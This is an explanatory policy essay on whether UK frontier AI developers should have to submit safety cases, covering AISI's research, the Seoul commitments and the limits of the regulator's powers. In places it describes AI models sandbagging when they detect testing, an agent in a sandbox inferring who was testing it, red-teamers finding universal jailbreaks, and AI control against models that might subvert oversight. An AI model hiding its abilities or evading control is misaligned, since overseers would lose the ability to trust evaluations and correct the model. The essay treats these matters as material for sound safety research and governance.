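# Safety cases as a possible legal requirement for frontier AI developers in the UK

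## What is a safety case, and who would have to write one?

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for believing that a system is safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil and gas installations have to write them. Since 2024, researchers, AI companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests and studies the most capable AI systems, have tried to adapt the method to AI models. No British law yet requires AI developers to write one. The policy question is whether a company should have to argue to a public authority that its model is safe before going ahead.

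During a 2026 inquiry by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. The evidence also showed that companies work to different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants mandatory safety assessments, with independent scrutiny, before any high-risk system goes into use. A safety case is one form such an assessment could take.

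### The definition and its four parts

AI researchers borrow their definition of a safety case from British defence procurement. Defence Standard 00-56, as quoted in the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), defines it as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, which makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system in a particular application and environment. AISI adopted the same definition when it set out its plans for safety cases in 2024.

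The words about application and environment matter a good deal for AI. A developer can offer a model through a website, with filters and monitoring, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download and alter. A safety argument that holds for the website may fail for the published weights, so the developer has to make its case for a particular setting.

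Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), break a safety case into four parts:

- The scope describes the system, the way people will get access to it and the conditions under which the argument holds.
- The objectives spell out what "safe enough" means, typically as a risk threshold, a level of risk above which the developer may not develop or deploy the system. The statement that the system meets them is the top-level claim of the case.
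- The arguments divide the top-level claim into smaller claims which, if all of them are true, imply it.
- The evidence supports those smaller claims. It can include test results, expert judgements, mathematical models and records of how the company runs its affairs.

The argument is the easiest of these parts to skip. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who study safety engineering and law at the University of York, objects to one published outline of a safety case for AI. The outline puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why that kind of evidence would establish the claim.

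Most of the documents that a developer might offer instead are missing the same step. A checklist records that the developer followed certain practices, and a test report gives scores. A model card, which often accompanies a release, summarises the model's design, intended uses and test results. Someone could read all of these and still not know why the results are good enough. The writer of a safety case has to argue that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. The distinction is a little blurred in practice, since Buhl and colleagues grant that developers' system cards, which are similar to model cards but longer, arguably already contain an unstated argument that the model is too weak to do serious harm.

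A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the developer. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer has successfully argued that it is safe. If a company's tests find nothing alarming, the company must still show that the tests were strong enough to find any danger.

The Ministry of Defence distinguishes a safety case, which is the whole body of argument and evidence, from a safety case report, which summarises the case at a given moment. Work on the case starts while the equipment is still a concept. The Ministry then expects, at a minimum, a report at the full business case and again before system acceptance, user trials, production and entry into service.

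Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have lost this part of the method and write safety cases mainly to justify a release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because test aircraft stayed in the air. The criticism is fair about what the AI work emphasises but less fair about its principles. Buhl and colleagues mostly use release as their example, but they describe a document that the developer builds up during training and revises after release. The criticism also shows that the question about going ahead is ambiguous, because a company goes ahead when it starts a large training run, when it uses a model internally, and again when it releases the model to the public.

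### A sketch with a number in it

Buhl and colleagues illustrate the method by sketching a safety case for an imaginary model. The scope of the case covers both the model and its deployment. The model has a trillion parameters, and its developer trained it with 10²⁶ computing operations and then tuned it on human feedback. Anyone with a free online account can use it through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. An AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected breaches of the usage policy to a member of staff.

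To meet the objective, the developer has to show that the system's chance in a given year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is less than one in ten million (10⁻⁷). No trial could confirm a figure that low, because reaching 95% confidence from observation alone would take about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe. The developer therefore has to infer it from other things that it can observe.

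The sketch uses an inability argument, which is that the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, even if it tries to. This argument depends on capability red lines, which are levels of dangerous ability that the model must not reach. The developer has to show that a model below all of the red lines could not cause such an event, and that this model is below them.

Some of the evidence helps determine where the limits should be set. The developer supplies an externally verified report on how it identified the risks, and the results of a consultation with named experts. Other evidence helps show where the model falls relative to those limits. This includes an evaluation report with the test script, so that others can rerun it, and a report by external red-teamers, who attack the system to find its weaknesses. The developer also forecasts how much more capable the model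 could become after release.

That forecast matters because the safety case expires. A released model can gain abilities without any change to its weights, as users find better prompts and build better scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. The developer in the sketch leaves one buffer for a year of such gains and another for further training, up to a tenth of the original computation (here 10²⁵ operations). Once the buffers run out, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

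Buhl and colleagues offer this example only as an illustration, and do not claim that a case with this structure or content would be sound or sufficient, even for near-term systems. One clear weakness is that the objective is a probability, while the evidence consists of test results, expert opinion and forecasts, none of which produces a figure anywhere near one in ten million. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use qualitative objectives, or proxies such as capability thresholds, and later ones to move towards measuring risk directly.

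They also expect the inability argument to stop working eventually. When a model crosses a red line, its developer instead needs a safeguard argument, which is that protective measures keep the risk from a capable system low enough. In 2024 they found much less scientific understanding of how to support such claims.

### From writer to decision-maker

A developer writes a safety case to inform a decision. A reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator, acts on the result. The reviewer has to check whether the smaller claims imply the top-level claim and whether the evidence supports them, and may repeat some of the tests. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an article for AISI, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues assign the review to a red team that tries to break the argument. The red team either returns the case to the writer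 with comments or approves it and passes it to the decision-maker, who can still send it back. In some industries, a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision.

How widely a safety case is shared outside the company makes a large political difference. A developer can write one purely for its own managers, which the AISI authors think is the most useful application at present. It can also share the case with an outside reviewer, or publish it in some form, as companies now publish model cards. In all three situations, the company chooses what to show and to whom.

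A law could make it compulsory for developers to submit their safety cases to a regulator. Buhl and colleagues describe a light version in which the regulator would have no power to penalise developers or restrict deployment. Officials would gain experience of reading safety cases and could ask for stronger powers if the risks turned out to be serious. Buhl and colleagues also mention that regulators could use a safety case after an incident to judge whether the developer had been negligent.

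An acceptance regime is stricter because the operator may not start the activity until a regulator has accepted its safety case, as in the nuclear industry. People who call for "mandatory safety cases" could mean submission or acceptance. If the law required only submission, a company could file a poorly argued safety case and release its model the next day.

### The systems and companies in question

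Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, so a model can drop out of the category when better ones appear. Buhl and colleagues use "frontier developers" to mean the organisations that design and train complete systems of this kind, and they counted only a handful in 2024. They exclude the far more numerous firms that build products on another developer's model.

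When the Commons committee opened its inquiry on 13 October 2026, it took evidence from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The first three are American, and Google DeepMind, though based in London, belongs to an American group. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) observes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of UK jurisdiction. Any British duty to write a safety case would therefore fall mainly on foreign companies that want to do business in Britain.

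Most frontier developers already have a safety framework, a company-wide policy that sets out which severe risks the company tracks, the thresholds at which it acts, and what it then does. A safety case concerns one system. Suppose a framework requires no extra safeguards for any model that scores below a certain level on a biology test. If a new model scores below that level, the developer can show that it followed its own policy. For a safety case, it would also have to show that the level is right and that the test measures the ability that matters. Buhl and colleagues say that, in general, the developer must justify the framework as well as comply with it.

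A safety case can complement a company's safety framework. A company may find it hard to specify years ahead which protections a future model will need, so it can instead promise in its framework that the safeguards will be sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk. That promise is vague on its own, but a safety case for each new model would let the company explain why it believes it has kept the promise.

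### What AISI is

AISI has the technical staff to read such a document, but no statutory power to demand one. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government policy paper that announced the body under its original name, gave it three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out research and to help governments, companies and academics exchange information. The paper stated that the institute was not a regulator, that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe", and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

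The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in November 2026 that the legal position was much the same. AISI still depends on voluntary cooperation, so it has no guarantee of seeing new models before release or hearing of incidents. Nothing obliges a company to act when AISI's assessment differs from its own.

Money is less of a problem for AISI. Its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI tests the most powerful models before their release, with their developers' consent. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham,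 warned MPs on 30 November 2026 that AI was nearing a dangerous tipping point, asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The committee wants Parliament to give compulsory powers to a new regulator, separate from AISI.

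## How has the AI Security Institute promoted safety cases?

AISI has no power to demand safety cases, so it has promoted them mainly by doing research that developers could use. It announced a programme in 2024 and released five publications between December 2024 and June 2025. It presented safety cases to developers as a method that would be useful to them and that they could adopt voluntarily. Its more recent announcements have focused on testing, best practice and international standards, and it is unclear how large a part safety cases play in that work.

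### A hub for research

In 2024, AISI mainly measured what AI models could do. In its plan for safety cases, AISI said this was enough for the models of the day. Those models lacked the abilities needed for the most severe outcomes, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so a developer could use capability tests alone to argue that they were safe in this respect. A much more capable model might need different arguments and evidence. AISI proposed to sketch these in advance, concentrating on loss of control and on highly autonomous models.

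AISI chose safety cases because developers take different approaches to safety in a field that changes quickly, and a safety case lets each developer argue from its own methods and its own way of deploying a model. AISI noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included something similar in their plans for highly capable models. It welcomed this, but described safety cases as just one important part of a developer's approach to safety.

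AISI wanted to "act as a hub" for research on safety case sketches, which are best guesses at what the argument for a particular system or safety method might be. It would write some sketches itself. It would also advise companies, civil society organisations and research groups, give them a place to discuss their work, and informally attack their sketches to find weak points.

By the time it published the plan, AISI had started work with several partners:

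- two frontier AI laboratories, which it did not name
- Apollo Research, on evaluations that use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model
- Redwood Research, on AI control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it tries to
- GovAI, on the types of evidence that a safety case could use
- another unnamed organisation, on automated AI safety.

AISI also planned to work with researchers on "guaranteed safe AI", who want mathematical assurances of safety. It was hiring machine learning scientists first and planned to add other expertise later. The plan mentions specialists in system safety, the engineering field that safety cases come from, only as people AISI was "talking" to. That may partly explain why some of them later objected to the results.

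AISI intended to publish its sketches where it could, so that anyone could inspect and build on them. When a collaboration was too sensitive to publish in full, it would arrange for people with different kinds of expertise to examine the work, and would publish whatever parts and lessons it could separate from the rest.

### Why start before anyone could write a full case?

AISI acknowledged in the same plan that nobody could yet write a full safety case for a model significantly more advanced than those of 2024. Experience with weaker models would help, but many details would be different. It still thought the work had to begin well before the cases were needed. Anyone who sketches a safety argument has to name the evidence it needs, and producing any missing evidence becomes a research task. AISI expected this to help researchers decide what to work on. It also thought many of the lessons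 would still apply even if safety methods changed.

The obstacles it listed were serious because every known approach to measuring or reducing the risks from very capable models depended on unsolved scientific or engineering problems. Anyone writing a safety case in 2024 would therefore have had to assume the results of experiments nobody had run, or the existence of methods nobody had invented.

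The evidence was another difficulty. AISI wanted safety cases to combine experiments, conceptual arguments and mathematics with facts about the company and the setting in which it deploys the model. It also wanted people to look for evidence against safety, for instance by writing countercases, which argue that the system is dangerous. A red team's failure to break a protective measure counts in the developer's favour only if the team was capable and had good reason to try hard, and the developer would have to argue that both were true.

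Researchers also disagreed about basic matters, including whether sufficiently capable models would try to subvert the measures meant to control them, whether people with help from other AI models could supervise models more capable than themselves, and whether formal proofs could ever apply to frontier systems. AISI saw these disagreements as a reason to publish sketches, because critics can only challenge an argument once someone has written it down.

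One objection was that the work would be wasted if AI progress levelled off before models became dangerous. AISI replied that nobody knew whether it would, so it made sense to prepare for both possibilities. AISI's later measurements have made the objection much weaker. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still.

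AISI asked for detailed sketches, even where the details were guesses, because readers can find flaws in a detailed argument more easily than in a general one. For example, if a developer relies on a red team to show that it can contain a model, the sketch should state where the developer will use the model, which controls are in place and whether the red team may keep trying new ways to break the model's restrictions. But a detailed sketch applies to fewer systems, so AISI also wanted safety case templates, which are reusable outlines that a developer fills in with evidence about its own system.

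AISI was less sure how formal safety cases should be. Safety engineers often draw their arguments as diagrams, using systems such as Goal Structuring Notation, which shows how each claim rests on others. AISI thought these methods could help with incomplete arguments, but that most of the crucial details would depend on scientific debate about experiments.

### The five publications

The AI Security Institute's *Safety Cases*, a page that collects its work on the subject, lists five items.

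| Date | Title | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2024 | Safety case template for frontier AI: A cyber inability argument | A reusable outline for arguing that a model is too weak to create new cyber risks |
| 28 January 2025 | A sketch of an AI control safety case | A sketch of how a developer might argue that it can safely use a model it does not trust |
| 10 February 2025 | Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety | An explanation of how developers could use safety cases and why they might want to |
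| 6 May 2025 | An alignment safety case sketch based on debate | A sketch built on debate, a method in which AI models help people to supervise AI models |
| 5 June 2025 | An example safety case for safeguards against misuse | A worked example of an argument that protective measures keep the risk from misuse low |

Only the first of these relies on the model being too weak to cause serious harm. The publications on control, debate and misuse deal with models that might be capable of it, and AISI had said in 2024 that such models would require new arguments.

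The move came at about the right time. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of AISI's tests. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. That year, a model completed for the first time a task that would normally require up to ten years' experience. These tests do not measure real-world damage. Even so, a developer with a leading model would now find it much harder to fill in the cyber template than when AISI began its tests. The template may still suit weaker models.

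In the same tests, AISI's red-teamers look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours, but they still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A developer could use these figures to argue that its safeguards had become harder to break. It would need a further argument to show that the remaining risk was acceptable, because an attacker may well be able to spend several hours on a jailbreak.

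Some safety engineers think AISI's work has poor foundations. Feakins and colleagues fault the cyber template for its missing argument. They trace both the template and the control sketch to an earlier framework by Clymer and colleagues, which they think departs too far from established practice. In their view, researchers recommend safety cases for AI because the method has worked in dangerous industries, but supporters cannot rely on that record if the AI version leaves out those industries' techniques.

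This is a good objection to invoking the reputation of nuclear engineering, but a weaker objection to AISI's original reasons for the programme. AISI wanted a format that would suit developers with different methods and expose gaps in the research, and a sketch can do both without following engineering practice closely. The objection would be much more serious if a company or regulator relied on one of these documents to approve a model.

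### The argument to developers

The "scalable approach" paper was AISI's most direct attempt to persuade companies. AISI presented it alongside a companion paper on emerging practices in safety frameworks, which gave companies an overview of how others were writing theirs. More than 11 developers' frameworks were public by then. The main paper offered a way to carry out the commitments in these frameworks.

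In their article for AISI, Buhl and colleagues examine how safety cases could help companies keep the commitments in their frameworks. These frameworks usually make development or deployment conditional on a system's capabilities and the protections around it, so someone has to decide whether each new model meets the conditions. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision in a form that other people can assess.

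The article gives three examples of how a company might use a safety case. In the most obvious one, a developer writes a safety case to check that a forthcoming system meets the commitments in the developer's framework, then sends it to a third party, which tries to find faults in it.

In the second, an engineering team is deciding during development whether to train a model to refuse questions about how to steal money from a bank. The developer has kept its safety case up to date throughout, so the engineers could use it to check whether the overall argument depends on such refusals or whether other protections already deal with the risk.

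In the last example, the model is already public and somebody posts a jailbreak on social media. The company's incident team looks at the safety case from the time of release, which may already cover this kind of jailbreak. If so, the team can use it to judge whether the existing safeguards are sufficient. Without such a record, the team would have to work out under pressure why the company had thought the release was safe.

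These examples partly answer the complaint that AI researchers treat a safety case as paperwork for launch day. AISI's 2024 definition also covered both training and deployment. Feakins and colleagues accept that the paper, which they cite as Hilton and colleagues, discusses steps during development and the assessment of risk, but find the discussion thin. They object to the paper's idea of a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage of development affect the others. They also read the paper as implying that arguments about a company's organisation and culture matter only for systems with low capabilities. They think the opposite may be true, because a powerful, poorly understood system needs a well-run company around it.

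Another objection is that writing a safety case can bias the people who write it. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. An employee asked to argue that a model is safe may well give less attention to signs that it is not. Safety engineers call a version of this problem "paper safety", in which the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. AISI's red-team review should help if the red team is free to reject the safety case. The team's independence is doubtful, however, when the company employs both the writers and the red team and wants to release the model.

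### What AISI said it did not know

At the start of 2025, AISI was recommending safety cases mainly for companies' internal decisions, and it made only modest claims about the method's progress. Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to argue robustly that frontier systems were safe, and that "full and correct safety cases" were therefore not yet possible.

Some of the gaps they listed concern the method. Researchers did not know how to word the top-level claim, which notation would work best, or how to quantify their confidence in an argument. They also did not know how far an argument or a test result for one system would apply to another.

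Other gaps concern the tests on which the arguments rely. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do. A future model might also sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability, and it would have a better opportunity to do so if it could tell it was being tested. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it put an open-source AI agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with some precautions against leaks. The agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment did not show that the agent sandbagged, but it did show that a safety case cannot simply assume a model is unaware of being tested.

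Buhl and colleagues were optimistic that researchers could solve many of these problems by writing more sketches and templates. That seems reasonable for the wording of claims or the choice of notation. Sketches seem less likely to settle whether a model is hiding its abilities, though they could show which experiments are missing.

### From safety cases to best practice

The last item on AISI's safety case page dates from 5 June 2025, so the public record of the programme is concentrated in six months. The programme may have continued out of public view, since AISI had warned that some of its collaborations would be sensitive. AISI's testing work, meanwhile, continued and drew interest abroad. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported in April that other countries wanted to learn from AISI after its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos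 model, and that Britain planned to publish in July best practice on evaluating models.

In October AISI took on a wider task, proposing to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. The proposal, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), followed a promise by the Prime Minister to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. AISI said that AI capabilities had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks were now appearing earlier, while companies were still developing their models.

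The AI Security Institute (AISI) also said that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Its 2024 plan and its 2025 article on how to use safety cases had not called for a law requiring developers to submit them either. Both are addressed to companies and researchers, and argue that safety cases are useful. When AISI published its report on trends in frontier AI in 2025, the government likewise said that the report was not intended to make policy recommendations. People who want compulsory safety cases can cite AISI's work on how to write one, but not as evidence that AISI supports compulsion.

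AISI may have practical reasons for restraint. It gets access to models before release under voluntary agreements, and in September 2026 those agreements looked fragile. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 to test before release, the first time it had left AISI out. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them.

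Relations had improved by October, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also conceded, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI needs the companies' cooperation and could lose it by campaigning for legal duties on them. AISI has not given this as its reason.

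AISI's influence on companies is hard to measure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mentions safety cases among the company's new processes, but OpenAI could have taken the idea from AISI, from other researchers or from older industries that use safety cases.

### The route to policymakers

Safety cases reached international policy discussions partly through researchers with links to AISI. According to Feakins and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities both took up the idea, drawing their definition from the paper by Clymer and colleagues and the GovAI paper by Buhl and colleagues. GovAI was one of AISI's first partners on safety cases, and Marie Buhl is the first author of both the GovAI paper and AISI's 2025 article. AISI therefore had close links to work that shaped these documents, but this does not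 show that it was responsible for including safety cases in them.

AISI's dealings with Parliament in September 2026 concerned more immediate matters than safety cases. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, in a letter that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. In a letter on the UK Parliament website, a committee complained that it had asked in July to meet AISI and had waited almost two months for a reply. AISI then proposed a date when Parliament would not be sitting. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce.

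AISI made a much greater impression with its letter to Prime Minister Burnham, which he asked it to publish on 30 November 2026. He quoted from it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers. AISI believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It said the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, includes a further passage in which AISI said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that it saw "no reliable evidence" that they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

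The last passage that Burnham and Reuters quoted bears directly on safety cases, although none of the passages mentions them. In 2024 AISI thought that developers could rely on tests showing that their models were too weak to escape human control, and it hoped to work out other arguments before anyone needed them. Two years later it saw the danger approaching and still lacked reliable evidence that the protective measures would hold. If AISI is right, a developer planning a substantially more capable model could write a safety case, but an honest one would lack its main evidence. Supporters of a legal duty could say that a regulator ought to see this gap. Opponents could reply that the law would require evidence that no developer can supply.

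10 Downing Street has said that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Florida in December, for discussion there. The announcement does not mention safety cases or specify what the standards will cover. It does list Burnham's wishes for an international agreement, including that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. The experts could do this by examining the argument in a developer's safety case.

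A standard can require a safety case. AISI's definition of a safety case comes from a British defence standard that requires contractors to produce one. An AI standard could likewise require a safety case and leave each developer to make its own argument. Alternatively, it could prescribe particular tests and controls, which would be easier to check but would give up the flexibility that attracted AISI to safety cases in 2024. Feakins and colleagues object to one such proposal, which would turn safety case arguments into fixed rules, because the rules would stay the same while the systems changed.

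Other governments may not want anything stricter than voluntary standards. All G20 members have endorsed the Carolina Principles, non-binding guidelines proposed by the United States, and their leaders are due to adopt them formally at the same summit. According to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, the guidelines call for sector-specific rules and no new regulatory bodies for AI. A voluntary standard that encouraged developers to write safety cases could fit within the guidelines, but a new British regulator with the power to reject those safety cases would be much harder to reconcile with Britain's endorsement of them.

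## What did companies promise at Seoul, and would a safety case keep the promise?

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies, including most leading AI developers, agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Among other things, they promised to publish the safety frameworks that AISI later wanted safety cases to support. The commitments do not mention safety cases, but they leave each company to judge whether its models' risks are low enough, and a safety case is one way to explain that judgement.

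### The signatories and the text

The British and South Korean governments secured the commitments together. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the original signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, reported that the UK government added Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, on 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris.

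The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), groups eight commitments under three outcomes. Commitments I to V are about identifying, assessing and managing risks effectively, Commitment VI is about accountability, and the last two are about openness to outsiders, including governments.

In commitment I, companies promised to assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider the model's capabilities, its setting and how well their protective measures work.

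Under commitment II, companies promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately reduced it, and to monitor how close each model comes to those thresholds. They should explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A note to the text lets them define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached one.

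Commitment IV is the most demanding and contains two different tests. A company promises to continue developing or deploying a model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds. "In the extreme", it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all if protective measures cannot keep the risk below them.

A company that does not know whether its safeguards work fails the first test, because it has not established that the risk is low enough. It could still claim that the second test does not apply, because it has not found that adequate safeguards are impossible. The first test is much closer to a safety case, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under either test, however, the company makes the assessment itself, against thresholds it has chosen.

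### Matching the commitments to a safety case

A safety case could help a company to show that it had kept each of the eight commitments, though some fit better than others.

| Commitment | What the company promises | Where a safety case would show it |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks throughout a model's life | The scope, which describes the system and its setting, and the test results in the evidence |
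| II | To set thresholds for intolerable risk | The objectives, with reasons for the choice of threshold |
| III | To explain how protective measures will keep risk within the thresholds | The arguments about safeguards, with evidence that they work |
| IV | To go ahead only if the remaining risk stays below the thresholds | The top-level claim and the decision based on it |
| V | To keep improving its methods of assessment and protection | Revised versions of the case |
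| VI | To keep commitments I to V and assign people and resources to them | Evidence about how the company runs its affairs |
| VII | To be open with the public and share more detail with trusted actors | A published summary, with the full case going to trusted actors |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks | Reports by outside reviewers and red-teamers |

A safety case matches the first four commitments most closely. Commitments V and VI involve research spending and the division of responsibilities, which are matters for the whole company, so the safety case for one model could record only part of what they require.

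A single safety case written just before release would not be enough for commitment I either, because it would not show that the company had assessed the risks before and during training. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) of Apollo Research proposes that companies commit in their frameworks to writing safety cases at several milestones in development and deployment. They would choose safety measures based on each case and how much confidence it justified, and revise the framework when a case exposed a weakness in it.

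### From a promise to the evidence for it

For example, suppose the risk that a company has promised to keep below a threshold is that criminals will use its model to carry out cyberattacks.

The company first has to decide how much risk is too much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest that it could, for example, require that the likelihood of cybercriminals using its system to cause a certain amount of economic damage not increase by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider such a risk threshold more principled than the increasingly popular capability threshold, which describes abilities that would make a system too dangerous.

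A capability is easier to test for than a change in likelihood, so the company's framework also needs a capability threshold. Meta's framework, for example, includes one for a model that can break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help.

The top-level claim of the safety case then applies the risk threshold to a particular model. The claim might be that this model, offered through this service with these safeguards, will not raise the likelihood of such damage by more than the permitted amount in the next year.

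If the model cannot carry out the attack, the developer can use an inability argument, which rests on two claims. The first is that the model lacks the ability, which the developer could support by testing whether it can break into practice networks, leaving a margin for better tools and prompts after release. The second is that no model without the ability could push the risk over the threshold. This is harder to support, because a model that helps with only half of an attack may still be very useful to a criminal who can do the rest. Tests of the model cannot show this, so the developer would need to study how such attacks happen and which steps hold attackers back.

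If the model can carry out the attack, the developer needs a safeguard argument instead. The developer would need evidence of how many attackers could get past the monitoring and the model's refusals, and how much damage they could do before anyone stopped them.

In practice, companies often fall short at the first step, which is defining how much risk they would tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* likewise found that many frameworks did not explicitly link capabilities to their possible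 real-world effects.

A developer that based a safety case on such a framework would have to set the missing threshold itself. A reviewer would then want to know whether the developer chose the figure before or after seeing the model's test results.

### More than a compliance statement

A company could try to show it had kept its promises by stating that it had followed its framework. Buhl and colleagues note in their GovAI paper that a safety case must also justify the framework itself.

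Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well on their test for having capability thresholds even if it had set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. They assessed whether a framework described the right processes, without judging how good those processes were. A compliance statement has the same weakness, but in a safety case the developer would have to explain why a model just below the threshold is safe enough.

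Under Commitment II, companies should already give part of that explanation by saying how they decided on their thresholds. Buhl and colleagues agree that a good framework should include this. But a company writes its framework in advance and for all its models. A threshold that made sense for a chatbot may be too lax for a system that can work unattended for days, and the developer has to address that possibility when it writes a safety case for the newer system.

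AISI's two papers of February 2025 divided the subject in much the same way. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) summarises what companies, governments and researchers then thought about how to write a framework. It sets out three core areas: identifying and assessing risks, reducing them, and governance. A company can cover all three without arguing that any particular model is safe. In their article for AISI, Buhl and colleagues leave that argument to safety cases.

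Writing a safety case would not by itself keep the Seoul promise, because Commitment IV is about what a company does with its model. If a developer wrote an honest safety case, found that the argument failed and released the model anyway, it would have broken the commitment. Outsiders could spot the breach more easily, but only if they could read the safety case.

### Which governments see the details?

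Commitment VII lets companies withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. A full safety case could easily meet the first condition, because it might describe the weak points in a model's safeguards. Companies should still share the more detailed information with trusted actors, including "their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

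The text defines a company's home government as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. None of the 20 signatories has its headquarters in Britain, unless one treats Google DeepMind as separate from Google. Eleven are American, three are Chinese, and the others come from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Canada and France. Britain helped to secure the commitments, but they gave it no special claim to the information.

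The earlier commitments also involve home governments. Companies should seek their input on thresholds, as appropriate, and consider the results of outside evaluations, including those by home governments and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". An American company could count AISI as such a body if the US government approved, or as an independent evaluator or trusted actor in its own right, but the British government would not make either decision.

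The Seoul text recommends that companies share information with their own government, but includes little about sharing it with other governments. This helps to explain how Anthropic could keep Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States in September 2026 without obviously breaking its promise.

The commitments are just as vague about when companies should share information. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers commitments I and VII together and asks what companies should tell governments at those stages. The commitments specify only "as appropriate". If Parliament required companies to submit safety cases to a British regulator, it would give Britain a right to information that the Seoul commitments did not.

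### No duty and no penalty

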